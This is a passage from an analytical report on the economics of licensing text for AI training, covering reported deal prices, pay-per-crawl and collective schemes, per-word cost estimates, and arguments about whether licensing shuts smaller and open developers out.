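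Oderinwale and Kazlauskas report that only seven of the 24 deals pay the people who created the data. In their table, however, eight do, nine do not, and the other seven are partial, unclear or not applicable. Several of the 24 are not sales of data, including Salesforce's purchase of a software company for about $8 billion, Meta's $14.3 billion stake in Scale AI, and Anthropic's settlement with authors. Without those three and the free web collections, 20 deals remain, of which seven pay creators, nine do not and four are unclear.

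The finding holds up better for text. Nine of the deals are sales of existing writing. Five of these pay the writers nothing extra, and two pay them a share. HarperCollins splits its fee equally with the author, and *Le Monde* gives its journalists 25% of the revenue, which they won through their unions. However, getting no extra payment is different for a News Corp staff reporter, who has already earned a salary for the article, than for a Reddit user, who has earned nothing.

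### The sums on record

Press Gazette, a British trade publication, keeps a running list of news publishers' agreements and lawsuits with AI companies, with entries up to the end of May 2026. The next table combines the best-documented prices from that list and from Oderinwale and Kazlauskas. Three of the figures come from the *Wall Street Journal*, whose owner, News Corp, is the seller in two of those deals.

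| Seller and buyer | Date | Payment | Origin of the figure | What it covers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| News Corp, OpenAI | May 2024 | Over $250 million across five years, part of it in credits for OpenAI's services | *Wall Street Journal* report | Use of US, UK and Australian titles in OpenAI's models |
| News Corp, Meta | March 2026 | Up to $50 million a year for at least three years | *Wall Street Journal* report | US and UK archives, and retrieval of new articles |
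| Reddit, Google | February 2024 | About $60 million a year | Reuters report | Training |
| New York Times, Amazon | May 2025 | $20–25 million a year | *Wall Street Journal* report | Training, and summaries and excerpts in products such as Alexa |
| Dotdash Meredith, OpenAI | May 2024 | At least $16 million a year | Axios report | Training, and answers in ChatGPT |
| Informa, Microsoft | May 2024 | Over $10 million at first, then three annual payments | Informa's trading update | Access to academic text and data |
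| Wiley, several AI companies | 2024 | $23 million | Wiley's filing to shareholders | Scientific text |
| HarperCollins, Microsoft | November 2024 | $5,000 a title | Authors Guild | Training on non-fiction books |

Only Informa and Wiley, both academic publishers, disclosed their figures in company documents. The figures for the large news deals come from unnamed sources or from a newspaper reporting on its own parent company. They may be right, but the details are vague. Nobody has said how much of News Corp's $250 million comes as credits, which cost OpenAI far less to provide than their list price.

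News Corp's two deals are the closest thing to a market price. OpenAI and Meta each agreed to pay around $50 million a year for overlapping sets of newspapers, though Meta negotiated after OpenAI's price was public and may simply have matched it. Oderinwale and Kazlauskas mark the OpenAI agreement as exclusive and say that this raised its price, but the exclusivity must have been limited, since News Corp licensed its American and British archives to Meta less than two years later.

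Most publishers get far less. In 2024 OpenAI was reportedly offering news organisations between $1 million and $5 million a year to train on their work. The magazine company Future signed with OpenAI that December and told investors the payment was "not financially material". An expert-written library can sell for a lot relative to its size. Chegg, a homework-help company, reported $11 million from AI companies in the first half of 2025, and the sales involved less than 5% of its library, according to Oderinwale and Kazlauskas.

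### The deals of late 2026

Meta has become one of the main buyers. In November 2026 it emerged that Condé Nast, which owns *Vogue*, *Wired* and *The New Yorker*, had signed a multi-year agreement with the company. According to Davies (2026), in *Condé Nast strikes AI licensing deal with Meta*, two people familiar with the matter said that Roger Lynch, then Condé Nast's chief executive, had announced it at an internal meeting of about 5,000 people. The price has not been made public. One consultant told Davies that product and lifestyle journalism would be useful for the shopping features in Meta's assistant.

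People Inc. (formerly Dotdash Meredith), another of Meta's partners, describes its agreement as flat access for several years. It told investors that Meta and Apple News contributed significantly to $52.7 million of "licensing and other" revenue in the third quarter of 2026. That official figure combines AI licences with other income, so it gives only a ceiling on what Meta paid that quarter.

Anthropic held out longer than its rivals against paying publishers because it believed fair use covered what it took from them. *Anthropic Just Paid a News Publisher for the First Time* (Ehsan, 2026), citing Adweek, reports that the company signed a deal with the Associated Press just before the US midterm elections of November 2026. The deal let Claude answer questions on election night with live polling data credited to the agency. Neither side disclosed the price or length of the deal, and nothing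 in the report suggests that it included the agency's archive. It is Anthropic's first known payment to a digital news publisher, but not its first to any publisher, since Oderinwale and Kazlauskas list the company among the buyers of Wiley's scientific text.

According to Editor and Publisher's *Apple strikes AI deals with national, international and local news publishers*, Apple offered to carry journalism from more than 20 news organisations through its Siri assistant, again on undisclosed terms.

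### Paying for training and paying for answers

These agreements cover two kinds of use. A training licence lets a developer include text in a model's training data. A display or retrieval licence lets a product look up an article when somebody asks a question, then summarise, quote or link to it, without the article having to enter the training data. Le Monde's 2025 agreement with Perplexity, an AI search company, covers use in answers and explicitly excludes training. The New York Times' agreement with Amazon covers both for one price.

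A developer pretraining an open-weight model needs only permission to train on the text. It has no use for permission to show today's headlines unless it also runs a search service, and the people who download the model would not inherit that permission. So it matters how much of the money pays for training.

Rob Kelly, a former licensing executive who hosts a media podcast, has logged 99 AI licensing deals and sees training becoming less prominent in them. The Media Copilot's *What 99 AI licensing deals reveal about the future of publishing* (2026) reports that, by his count, the vast majority of deals announced in 2024 included training, while 40% to 50% now emphasise it. A deal can include training rights without emphasising them, so some of the fall may come from comparing two different measures.

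Press Gazette's list describes what each agreement covers, which allows a rough check. Between December 2023 and the end of May 2024, OpenAI signed with Axel Springer, Le Monde, Prisa Media, the Financial Times, Dotdash Meredith, News Corp, The Atlantic and Vox Media. The descriptions point to training in all of these deals except those with The Atlantic and Vox Media, though only as likely for the Financial Times. From June 2024 to April 2025, OpenAI signed with Time, Condé Nast, Hearst, Future, Axios, Schibsted, The Guardian and The Washington Post. The descriptions of these later deals are about summaries, quotations and links in ChatGPT, and none mentions training.

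So the shift looks real, at least for news, and it seems to have come earlier than Kelly's figures imply. Among the later news agreements on the list, only the one between the New York Times and Amazon clearly includes training. News Corp's agreement with Meta probably does too, since it covers an archive, and so probably does the British publisher Reach's with Amazon, since it supports Amazon's Nova model. A weakness of this check is that the descriptions come largely from press releases, and a publisher whose journalists dislike the idea of training has good reason to mention only links. Even specialist reporters disagree about Meta's seven deals of December 2025. Press Gazette describes them as adding real-time content to Meta's assistant, while Davies writes that they bring the content into its Llama language model.

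Buyers have had good reasons to change what they pay for. In mid-2024 OpenAI was testing a search product, which needs current articles. American developers can defend training as fair use, but that defence does not give them access to new articles when a publisher blocks their crawlers.

Developers still spend heavily on training data, but more of the money now goes to material that is not on the web. Mercor's annualised revenue had reached about $450 million by September 2025, nine times what News Corp gets from OpenAI in a year. That money pays for experts' time and for Mercor's own services. Much of the work is for the later stages of training, and it comes in far smaller quantities than pretraining text. Kelly himself does not think the training market is finished.

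### Terms a crawler can read, and tolls it can pay

Individually negotiated contracts suit a large buyer and a large seller. For everyone else, the negotiation can cost more than the text is worth, which was Sag's objection to licensing at the scale of the web. Several newer schemes try to remove the negotiation.

One option is to publish the terms in a form that software can read. Robots.txt can only be used to allow crawlers or ask them to stay out. Really Simple Licensing (RSL), a standard that a group of web publishers launched in September 2025, adds a line to that file pointing to a second file with licence terms. A site owner can use it to allow search indexing but not training, or to allow training in return for a credit, a subscription, or a payment for each page crawled or each time an answer draws on the page. Developers can collect these terms from millions of sites automatically,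 but they can also ignore them. As with robots.txt, whoever runs the site may not own the text.

In July 2025 Cloudflare, whose network carries the traffic of a large share of websites, began testing pay-per-crawl, which lets site owners charge AI crawlers for each page. When a crawler requests a page, Cloudflare's server replies with the price and the little-used web status code 402, "Payment Required". If the crawler repeats the request with an agreement to pay, it gets the page, and Cloudflare bills the crawler's operator and passes the money to the site. Owners can also give particular crawlers free access or block them.

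Enforcement is much stronger here than with a text file, provided that Cloudflare can recognise the crawler. But the toll covers only the visit, and the terms attached to the page determine what the visitor may do with it afterwards. The toll also doesn't apply to copies already in circulation, so a developer can still download a Common Crawl snapshot containing the same page for free.

Other schemes pay according to use. Perplexity set aside $42.5 million to divide among publishers according to how often its browser's users and AI agent draw on their articles, Columbia Journalism Review reported. Microsoft is building a marketplace where its Copilot assistant is the first buyer. ProRata, a start-up with its own AI search engine, promises publishers half the revenue from answers that use their work. More than 500 publications had signed up by June 2025, but as far as Kelly knew in September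 2026, ProRata had not yet paid them anything.

### Publishers acting together

News publishers have also started to organise. SPUR, the Standards for Publisher Usage Rights coalition, began in February 2026 with The Guardian, the Financial Times, The Telegraph, the BBC and Sky News. More than 40 organisations joined in October, including the New York Times, The Economist and The Atlantic, as Tobitt (2026) reported in *New York Times among surge of sign-ups to publisher AI coalition SPUR*. Its members are trying to agree common standards for licensing deals, but the coalition does not sell licences, so they still negotiate separately with each AI company.

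The Internet Licensing Collective, the new name of the publisher-led non-profit behind RSL, sells blanket licences. It has more than 3,000 media brands, according to *Yahoo Scout wird erster Kunde des Lizenzkollektivs ILC* (Seyfferth, 2026). Yahoo became its first customer in November 2026. Under the agreement, described in *Yahoo becomes first licensee of ‘Spotify-like’ collective AI content licensing model* (Guaglione, 2026), Yahoo pays a single fee that lets its AI search engine, Scout, use the articles of every publisher in the collective. The collective divides the money according to how much of each publisher's work Scout uses and whether Scout credits the publisher. A publisher whose article helped to check a fact may get less than one whose reporting Scout displays and credits.

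Doug Leeds, one of the collective's founders, would not tell Guaglione how much Yahoo pays. Yahoo owes a percentage of its revenue from the service, and the percentage rises as that revenue grows. Leeds says this lets newcomers in, because a company with few sales would owe little. This structure is much better for a small developer than a flat $50 million fee.

Yahoo bought the right to use articles in answers, though, and the collective has not announced a customer for training. A fee based on revenue would also be hard to apply to a model that its developer gives away, because the companies earning money from the model would not have signed the licence. The collective's licence covers only publishers who have joined, unlike the extended collective licences of the Nordic countries.

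On the day of the Yahoo announcement, the consultancy Mather Economics estimated that collective licensing could bring publishers between 15% and 35% of AI companies' revenue if the whole industry took part. It based the estimate on a model that uses OpenAI's and Anthropic's current revenue and research into how training data affects performance. No known deal comes close to that share.

### What the deals come to per thousand words

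These prices can only be compared per unit of text, and the parties almost never say how much text a deal covers. The calculations for the three deals below therefore assume an amount.

- **HarperCollins and Microsoft.** An average non-fiction book has 80,000 words.
- **The New York Times and Amazon.** Sag and Yu's estimate of the newspaper's output comes to about 36 million words a year. Amazon may be paying only for a year's new articles, or also for the archive, here taken as a century at the same rate.
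- **Reddit and Google.** Reddit's users write two billion posts and comments a year, with 20 words in each. This is only a guess at the order of magnitude.

| Deal | Payment | Words | Price per thousand words |
|---|---|---|---|
| HarperCollins and Microsoft | $5,000 a book | 80,000 | $62.50 |
| New York Times and Amazon, new articles only | $20–25 million a year | 36 million | $560–$690 |
| New York Times and Amazon, with the archive | $20–25 million a year | 3.6 billion | $5.60–$6.90 |
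| Reddit and Google | $60 million a year | 40 billion | $1.50 |

The first price in the table is the most reliable, because it is set per book and book lengths do not vary wildly. It is about 60% higher than the $39 per thousand words implied by Anthropic's settlement with authors, on the same assumption. The New York Times figures differ by a factor of a hundred depending on a fact that neither the Times nor Amazon has published. They are also too high as prices for training, because Amazon is also paying to use excerpts in its products, and perhaps to avoid a lawsuit. Google's price per word for Reddit would be even lower if the deal includes the site's nearly 20 years of older discussion.

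Comma-1T trained on a trillion tokens, or 750 billion words. That much text would cost $1.1 billion at Reddit's price, $4 billion to $5 billion at the Times' lower price, and $47 billion at HarperCollins' price. But nobody buys that much text at these rates, and a seller would surely accept less per word for a larger order. The newer tolls on crawling could be cheaper by orders of magnitude. At an assumed cent per page of 1,000 tokens, a developer could crawl a trillion tokens for $10 million, if enough good sites agreed to that price.

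This spread in prices is to be expected, because the text already exists. Selling an archive to one more buyer costs a publisher almost nothing, which is why Kelly describes licensing revenue as "gravy". Production costs therefore don't set a minimum price, and the price depends on how badly the buyer wants the text and what else it could use. Blog posts and forum comments have close substitutes, so their price should be low. A specialised book may have no substitute, so its price could be higher.

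### The cost of paying people to write it

Another way to value a training set is to estimate what it would cost to produce again. In a 2025 position paper, *The Most Expensive Part of an LLM Should Be Its Training Data*, Nikhil Kandpal and Colin Raffel, two of the researchers behind the Common Pile, did this for 64 language models released between 2016 and 2024. They estimated that paying people to write each model's training data from scratch, even at very low wages, would have cost 10 to 1,000 times as much as training the model.

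The sums are so large because text takes a lot of labour to write. Someone who writes 500 words an hour at the US federal minimum wage of $7.25 costs $14.50 per thousand words. At that rate, a trillion tokens would cost nearly $11 billion, and the 36 trillion that Alibaba used for Qwen 3 would cost about $390 billion. Most people write more slowly when they have to do research, and a doctor or a programmer costs far more than $7.25 an hour.

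Kandpal and Raffel use the estimate to argue that developers owe a great deal to the people whose work they train on. It is good evidence of how much labour goes into a training set, but a poor guide to what a licence should cost. A licence buys only a copy, and the owner can license the same text again, as News Corp did. Readers, advertisers or employers have often already paid for the writing, and many people write forum posts without expecting payment. Replacement cost is close to the actual price when the text a developer needs does not exist yet, as in Mercor's business.

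On the assumed word counts, Reddit's price per thousand words and the Times' lower price are both well below the minimum-wage figure, and HarperCollins' price is about four times higher. These results are unsurprising, because Google is buying access to text that exists in bulk, whereas nobody could write a publishable history book at 500 words an hour.

### What the public figures leave out

Reported prices come mostly from large publishers, so an average of them would overstate what a typical publisher receives. According to the Reuters Institute, OpenAI appears to sign one licensing deal per country, usually with the largest publisher. Large publishers have lawyers who can sue and famous names that a chatbot benefits from citing, and theirs are the contracts that newspapers write about. Kelly thinks medium-sized publishers are in the worst position, because they lack the large publishers'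 lawyers and have more to lose than small sites that mainly want readers to find them.

Failed negotiations leave little public record. CNN said it had tried to agree terms with Perplexity before suing it in May 2026, but neither company published its offer. A Danish publishers' body that took OpenAI to court in February complained that the company would not negotiate seriously. Completed deals would understate what owners ask if buyers walk away from high prices, and overstate what buyers would pay most owners if owners turn down low offers. Outsiders cannot tell which effect is larger. Oderinwale and Kazlauskas call their list of deals incomplete but representative. They cannot know that it is representative, because most contracts are private.

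Both sides also have reasons to influence how a deal is presented in public. A publisher wants the next buyer to see a big number, so "up to $50 million a year" may describe a maximum that depends on conditions. A developer defending a lawsuit may prefer to call a deal a partnership, because a licence could weaken its fair use defence, as Meta's staff feared. Google's agreements of December 2025 involved payments to publishers, as far as Press Gazette could establish, but Google did not describe them as licences.

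Filings by listed companies are the most reliable evidence, because misleading shareholders is illegal. Even these filings give a total for a year or a contract and leave out how many words were licensed, how long the buyer may keep them and whether it may train on them. A small developer would need these details to judge whether a quoted price was reasonable.

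## Economic arguments about whether licensing shuts out smaller developers

News Corp's two AI contracts each bring in about $50 million a year, more than most universities, non-profits and start-ups could spend on a whole model. Licensing might still not shut these smaller developers out, because text owners might charge them less, or they might manage without the text, or copy it and never be sued. Economists and lawyers disagree about how likely these outcomes are.

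### Why a flat fee is harder on a small developer

Unlike most things a company buys, text is not used up when a developer trains on it, so a thousand developers can train on the same newspaper archive. A flat licence fee is a fixed cost, because each developer pays the same amount whether its finished model has a thousand users or a hundred million. The cost of processor time, by contrast, grows with every question the model answers. Spread over a hundred million users, the licence fee comes to almost nothing per user. A developer with few users has to recover it through higher prices or pay it out of investors' money.

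The numbers in this example are invented. Two developers, one large and one small, each earn $200 a year per user. An owner offers its archive for either a flat $20 million a year or 0.1% of revenue, and the large developer would pay the same under both options. Each developer also needs contracts with 200 other owners, and each contract takes $50,000 of lawyers' and engineers' time.

| | Large developer | Small developer |
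|---|---|---|
| Users | 100 million | 100,000 |
| Revenue | $20 billion | $20 million |
| Flat fee, per user | $0.20 | $200 |
| Flat fee, share of revenue | 0.1% | 100% |
| Fee of 0.1% of revenue | $20 million | $20,000 |
| The same fee, per user | $0.20 | $0.20 |
| Cost of negotiating 200 contracts | $10 million | $10 million |
| Negotiating cost, share of revenue | 0.05% | 50% |

At the flat price of $20 million, the small developer would have to spend its entire income on the archive, so it would not buy, and the owner would earn $20 million from the large developer alone. If the owner instead charged each developer a share of its revenue, both could afford the archive, and the owner would earn $20,000 more because a second copy costs almost nothing to supply. An owner trying to maximize its income therefore has a reason to charge small buyers less, as software companies do with student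 discounts.

Charging small developers less has several problems. A large buyer that found out about the $20,000 price would ask for it too. Checking the small developer's accounts could cost the owner more than the fee. And the negotiating costs in the table would take half the small developer's revenue even if all 200 owners gave their text away. The economist Christian Peukert, in a 2025 essay for ProMarket, a competition policy site at the University of Chicago, lists negotiating, auditing and integrating large content agreements as fixed costs that smaller AI firms cannot bear.

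Exclusive licenses are a separate problem because they prevent other developers from buying the data at any price. Peukert points out that volume discounts or early access for the first buyer can have much the same effect without an exclusivity clause.

Checking where text came from is also a fixed cost, which grows with the number of sources rather than the number of users. Developers who use only permitted text bear it too. Kandpal and colleagues did much of this checking by hand, while a developer relying on fair use could skip it. Small developers are at less of a disadvantage here, though, because one group can do the checking and publish the results for everyone.

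### Text compared with compute and staff

Pretraining is a large fixed cost, so the burden of a licence fee depends on its size relative to the rest of the budget. The most useful figures come from open-weight models whose developers disclose what they used. *What Open Technology Tells us about the Costs of AI*, an unfinished draft, adds up the training of DeepSeek v3.2, including the v3 model it was developed from. The total is 16 trillion tokens and 3 million processor-hours, worth about $12 million at market rates. The draft's estimates for open models range from under $1 million to this figure.

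These costs cover only the main training runs. The draft cites research that experiments and data generation can double the compute bill. It mentions salaries but gives no figure, so the next table assumes a team of 50 people at $300,000 each. The licence prices are reported or estimated figures from the record of deals.

| Item | Cost |
|---|---|
| Compute for DeepSeek v3.2 | $12 million |
| Experiments and data generation, at most | $12 million |
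| Staff for one year (assumed) | $15 million |
| Ten billion tokens at Reddit's estimated price | $11 million |
| One large news group's archive for one year | $50 million |
| All 16 trillion tokens at one cent per 1,000 (assumed) | $160 million |
| All 16 trillion tokens at Reddit's estimated price | $18 billion |

At Reddit's price, a developer could not afford to license all its training text. The text would cost as much as the compute at about 75 cents per million tokens, and Google pays Reddit roughly 1,500 times that rate if the guess about Reddit's output is right. Licensing a selection is more realistic. Buying ten billion tokens, slightly more than the Swedish news archive that improved BonLM, would add less than a third to the budget above. But a single contract like News Corp's would cost more than the compute, experiments and staff combined.

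Relative to their size, small developers would face much higher licensing costs than large ones. Meta's abandoned budget for books was a few per cent of the revenue it expected from generative AI in 2025. Compute for the larger Common Corpus model would have cost about $92,000 at the rate implied by the DeepSeek figures. For a project of that size, even a $1 million licence would be the main expense after salaries.

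### Do large firms license text to raise rivals' costs?

Large AI companies have been paying for text while telling courts they don't need permission to train on it. Mark Lemley of Stanford and Jacob Noti-Victor of Cardozo School of Law offer an explanation in *Anticompetitive Acquiescence* (2025). They use the title phrase for a company's decision to accept a cost it could have avoided because the cost hurts its competitors more.

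Their argument starts from the fourth fair use factor, the effect on the market for the work. Models rarely output near-copies of training documents, so copyright owners find it hard to show lost sales. But courts increasingly let owners count lost licence fees as harm if a market for such licences exists or is developing. No market for AI training licences existed when owners began suing in 2022. OpenAI, Amazon and others are creating one by signing deals, and a future court may treat that market as a reason to reject fair use. The companies that trained before the market existed would then have got their text for free, while a newcomer would have to pay up front or risk losing in court.

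Lemley and Noti-Victor compare this to music streaming. For almost a decade, streaming services paid a type of royalty they arguably didn't owe, and Congress then made it compulsory with little controversy. They don't go as far as saying that AI companies sign deals to hurt rivals, since the law is uncertain and a company might pay simply to avoid a lawsuit. Lemley discloses that he represents Anthropic and Stability AI in some of the pending cases and used to represent Meta, which gives him a stake in the question.

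Their account of the law has had mixed results since then. The two California judges who ruled on books in 2025 refused to count lost training fees. In the Meta ruling, quoted by the copyright blog Copyhype, the judge reasoned that every plaintiff in a fair use case loses a potential fee for the disputed use, so counting that loss would decide every case for the owner. Lemley and Noti-Victor make the same objection and want other judges to adopt it.

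The appeals court that ruled against Ross Intelligence, a legal search start-up, in September 2026 took a different view. Ross had trained its search tool on headnotes, the short summaries of legal points that Thomson Reuters' editors write for its Westlaw service. According to Mills (2026), in *AI Training Fair Use Blocked Where Licensing Markets Exist*, the court found that the market for licensing headnotes as training text was "rapidly developing", and that the absence of licences to outside companies did not disprove this. Mills' title overstates the ruling, since the market was one of several factors. Judge Montgomery-Reeves (2026), in *Thomson Reuters Enterprise Centre GmbH; West Publishing Corp v. Ross Intelligence Inc*, stressed that Ross wanted to compete directly with Westlaw and used the headnotes for a very similar purpose.

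Courts may well give weight to a licensing market, as Lemley and Noti-Victor feared. But in the Thomson Reuters case, the court's evidence for that market included the company's use of its headnotes in its own AI products. If an owner can show a developing market that way, big AI companies' contracts affect a newcomer's legal position less than the theory implies. A ruling that used OpenAI's or Amazon's contracts against a smaller developer would support the theory much better.

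The evidence suggests that large developers do not sign licensing deals in order to raise newcomers' costs. Meta's staff saw the effect Lemley and Noti-Victor describe and treated it as a reason not to license books. Google avoided calling its payments to publishers licences. A company trying to establish that everyone must pay for training would advertise its training licences, yet most of the recent news deals are for showing current articles in answers. The deals could still raise newcomers' costs unintentionally.

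### Would owners sue a small developer?

A rule that requires licences costs a start-up nothing if nobody enforces it. Shishene Jing, a lawyer who investigated the AI industry at the US Federal Trade Commission, makes this point in a 2026 reply to Lemley and Noti-Victor. A copyright suit over training needs technical experts and often years of litigation, and it costs about as much against four engineers as against a $100 billion company. The possible winnings are very different. In rough terms, an owner gains from suing only if

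*chance of winning × the smaller of the damages and the defendant's assets > cost of the suit*

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a copyright owner would spend $5 million on a suit with a 50% chance of winning $100 million in damages. Against a start-up with $2 million in the bank, the owner's expected recovery is $1 million, for an expected loss of $4 million. Against a company with more than $100 million, the expected recovery is $50 million, for an expected gain of $45 million.

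Jing points out that the defendants in AI copyright cases are almost all rich companies, such as OpenAI, Microsoft, Meta, Google and Anthropic, even though small AI companies are far more numerous. Jing also cites the same pattern in other areas of law. Research on companies that buy patents in order to sue found that a one-standard-deviation increase in a firm's cash roughly doubled its odds of becoming a target, even when the cash had nothing to do with the alleged infringement. The exception is firms that send thousands of cheap, standard demand letters to small businesses and settle for a few thousand dollars each. Jing thinks copyright suits over training are too expensive for this approach, at least for now.

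Ross does not fit Jing's prediction well. Thomson Reuters sued the start-up in 2020 and was still pursuing the case in an appeals court long after the company had stopped operating. Jing's calculation leaves out the wish to stop a competitor, a motive that has little to do with damages. Stevens & Lee's *Third Circuit Poised to Decide Whether Training an AI Model on Copyrighted* summarises Thomson Reuters' argument that Ross had sold itself as a cheaper replacement for Westlaw. A start-up that builds a general-purpose model from millions of sources does not threaten any single owner in the same way, so Jing's prediction probably holds better for it.

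Jing also considers the objection that a bad precedent could scare investors away even without a lawsuit, and answers that well-advised investors know copyright owners don't sue poor companies. But investors fund a start-up in the hope that it will become rich, and its earlier copying would then be worth suing over. When Ross announced its closure in December 2020, it said the lawsuit had left it unable to raise money or find a buyer.

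Jing's argument is even less reassuring for non-profits and public bodies. A university has assets and a reputation to lose, and a ministry can hardly base a national model on the hope that nobody will sue. Fully open developers are also cheaper to sue, because anyone can search the published training data for their own work, whereas the authors suing Meta needed court orders to learn what it had copied.

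Jing accepts that small developers could lose this protection if copyright owners join collective bodies, because one organisation could then issue standard licences and bring standard claims against many developers at low cost. Jing is more worried about exclusive contracts, which lock other developers out of a collection whatever the courts decide about fair use.

### Is data a barrier to entry?

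Peukert and Kristelia García, a law professor writing in the same 2025 series, expect licensing to concentrate the market unless everyone can buy text on standard terms. García calls the result a "data moat". A start-up can't bid for a nine-figure contract or offer a publisher free use of a leading AI product as part of the price. Peukert expects concentration among sellers too. Only the largest publishers and platforms can negotiate with AI companies, so independent writers and small forums receive nothing and may stop publishing openly. Newcomers would then have an older, lower-quality web to train on, while established companies kept their private supplies.

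Peukert adds that developers must keep buying text because it loses value as the world changes. His evidence is a field experiment in which personalised news recommendations stopped working after a day and a half without fresh data on what each reader had clicked. This is very weak evidence about pretraining text, most of which describes things that change slowly.

García's examples of exclusive deals are also out of date. The essay describes OpenAI's contracts with Reddit and News Corp as exclusive access to archives, but both sellers also have deals with other AI companies. Those other buyers are Google and Meta, both established companies, so the deals are weak evidence about small developers' access.

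Abbott and Marar (2026) make the opposing case in *Is Data Really a Barrier to Entry?*, a paper from the Mercatus Center, a free-market research centre at George Mason University. They define a barrier narrowly, as an entry cost that delays or hinders entry in a way that leaves consumers worse off than they would be under whatever policy might fix it. They treat buying data as a capital cost like any other, and argue that a promising newcomer can raise the money where capital markets work well. They add that data owners have good reason to sell to both large and small firms, and that developers can also use free web collections, synthetic text and existing open-weight models.

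They support this with the record of new companies. By November 2024, 17 laboratories had models that outperformed the original GPT-4. OpenAI overtook Google despite having far less user data. Anthropic had raised about $5 billion by March 2024, and the French company Mistral had raised more than $500 million. They conclude that Google and Meta gained no decisive advantage from owning vast amounts of data.

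These companies' record is good evidence that a developer can enter the market without owning a search engine or a social network. It is weak evidence about licensing, because they entered while web text was free to copy. Abbott and Marar note that most popular models of the period trained on publicly available web data, and one of their examples of an open dataset, the Pile, included the pirated books in Books3. Their examples of small entrants had hundreds of millions of dollars, so they are weak evidence about a university or a national library. In their market figures from December 2025, ChatGPT and Microsoft's Copilot, which both ran on OpenAI's models, together had 73.9% of chatbot use, which is poor support for calling the market fiercely competitive.

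The disagreement is partly about what to measure. Abbott and Marar care about whether the market serves consumers well, and a market with six strong companies may do that while leaving no room for the public and non-profit developers that other people want. The rest of the disagreement is factual and depends on evidence that is mostly missing.

The most direct evidence would be the prices owners quote to small developers. Licensing is little obstacle if a publisher that charges OpenAI $50 million would license a university for a few thousand dollars. If the publisher doesn't reply to the university's email, the fixed-cost argument is right whatever the published price. Contracts would also show how long exclusive terms last. Meta's failed attempt to license books suggests that even a rich buyer can struggle to find anyone with the right to sell.

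The effect of exclusive deals on smaller developers also depends on how much a model gains from text available only under licence. Removing text from opted-out sites and news publishers made almost no difference to a small English model, while publishers' text clearly improved a Norwegian one. If that pattern holds at larger sizes, exclusive deals for English news would do newcomers little harm, but an exclusive deal for a small language's main newspapers could keep everyone else from building a good model in that language.

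If US appeals courts required licences for ordinary web text, researchers could test whether licensing shuts out smaller developers. They could count the new organisations that still pretrained models, and compare the United States with countries that allow unlicensed copying. Williams (2026) reported in *Where US Courts Stand on AI Training* that the legal question was still open in November 2026. Without such a ruling, the companies that entered the market show only that entry was possible without licences.

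Copyhype points out that collecting, cleaning and processing even free text at this scale is expensive, so small developers would be at a disadvantage even if there were no copyright law. They can avoid much of this work by downloading FineWeb, a public dataset of cleaned web text, but they can't get a license from a publisher such as News Corp that way.

### Why fully open developers gain least from buying text

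A fully open developer publishes its training data so that others can inspect it, correct it and train on it. Training licences rarely allow this. They cover copies made inside one company, because nobody else needs to buy an archive once a developer has posted it online. An owner who hopes to sell an archive to five companies for $10 million each would want around $50 million from a developer who intended to publish it, even though that developer would benefit no more from the text than any other buyer.

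A fully open developer with an ordinary licence can either leave the text out or train on it and keep that part of the data secret, in which case the model is no longer fully open. Publishing a list of the licensed titles, or statistics about them, gives outsiders some information but not enough to repeat the training.

Open-weight developers who keep their data private avoid this problem, but they may find it harder to earn back a licence fee because anyone can download the model, including competitors who paid nothing towards the licence. *Competing for the Future of AI* (Jamison and Yu, 2026) uses data from the model-sharing site Hugging Face to estimate how companies decide how open to make their models. In its preliminary results, the short-term benefits of openness covered less than half of its costs. Companies seem to release models anyway because outside developers adapt them, and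 what the companies learn from those adaptations improves their next models. The paper did not study licence fees, but a fee would widen the short-term loss. Its estimates depend on strong modelling assumptions and few years of data, and they describe companies, not non-profits with other reasons to be open.

The licence would also have to cover the model itself. Large models can memorise whole books, so a copyright owner might reasonably charge more when anyone can download the parameters.

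### Four remedies

Governments have tried or considered four main ways to make text available to developers who cannot negotiate hundreds of contracts. The effects of these approaches differ most for fully open developers, who need the right to publish the text.

| Remedy | What a small developer pays | Right to publish the text | Governments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Broad exception to copyright | Nothing for permission | Rarely | Adopted by Japan and Singapore, and by the EU with an opt-out |
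| Collective licence | One negotiated fee | Only if the agreement grants it | Adopted by the Nordic countries for other uses; proposed for AI by Spain |
| Statutory payment or levy | A fixed rate or a share of revenue | Unlikely | Proposed by India's commerce ministry and Brazil's Senate |
| Publicly funded open collection | Nothing | Yes | Funded by Norway and the Netherlands |

#### Broad exceptions

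Japan's copyright exception, in force since 2019, allows copying for data analysis and other purposes that do not involve enjoying a work's expression, unless the use unreasonably harms the copyright owner. Singapore's 2021 law allows anyone with lawful access to a work to copy it for computational analysis, and contracts cannot override this. In the United States, a broad fair use ruling would have a similar effect, and the Justice Department has argued for one.

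Allowing training without a licence is the cheapest remedy for a small developer, since it removes both fees and negotiation. Tori Noble, writing on the technology policy site Techdirt, argues that a licensing requirement would leave only the largest corporations able to build language models. Lawfare, a law and policy site, argues that limits on copyright help challengers, and history supports this. US courts refused to let copyright owners stop cable companies from carrying broadcasts, and they did not hold the makers of video recorders responsible for what viewers copied. But cable companies and video recorders delivered existing programmes to more viewers, whereas a model can produce new text that competes with the writing it was trained on.

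The best objection to relying on a copyright exception is that legal permission to train on text doesn't give developers access to it. The Foundation for American Innovation, a technology think tank, notes in *When Fair Use Fails* (2025) that publishers have been putting more of their work behind barriers even though fair use law hasn't changed. If an exception pays publishers nothing, they have good reason to continue, and only developers who can afford to pay for access will have the text.

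#### Collective licences

A single agreement covering a whole field would remove most of the negotiating costs in the worked example. Some collecting societies already sell AI licences to businesses. Peukert names the Copyright Clearance Center in the United States, the Copyright Agency in Australia and VG WORT in Germany. Spain's culture ministry drafted a decree in late 2024 to allow extended collective licences for AI training, but withdrew it in January 2025 after authors and artists objected.

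Collective licensing works only where an organization represents the writers, and none represents the people who write the everyday web prose missing from collections of permitted text. Where a collecting society does exist, it may be the only seller in its field, so small developers need a regulator or a tribunal to keep the price down. Jing warns that such a society would also have the means to pursue these developers.

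#### Statutory payment and levies

In this approach, the law grants permission and sets the price. Peukert proposes a blanket licence for copyrighted web text, with a public body reviewing the fees and larger AI companies paying a larger share. García would limit intervention to exclusive deals. After about six months, any developer could use the same text at a statutory rate. The law would make that rate slightly less attractive to owners than a fair private bargain, to discourage exclusive deals. *When Fair Use Fails* proposes a still narrower licence, which would apply only to valuable text that its producer might otherwise withdraw, and only after voluntary negotiations had failed.

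A committee at India's commerce ministry proposed the broadest government version in December 2025. Under its proposal, developers could train on any work they had lawfully accessed, owners could not refuse, and developers would pay royalties once they earned money from their models. Brazil's Senate passed an AI bill in December 2024 that would entitle owners to payment for training. A charge on revenue suits small developers, as the 0.1% fee example shows, and a non-profit that gave its model away would owe little or nothing.

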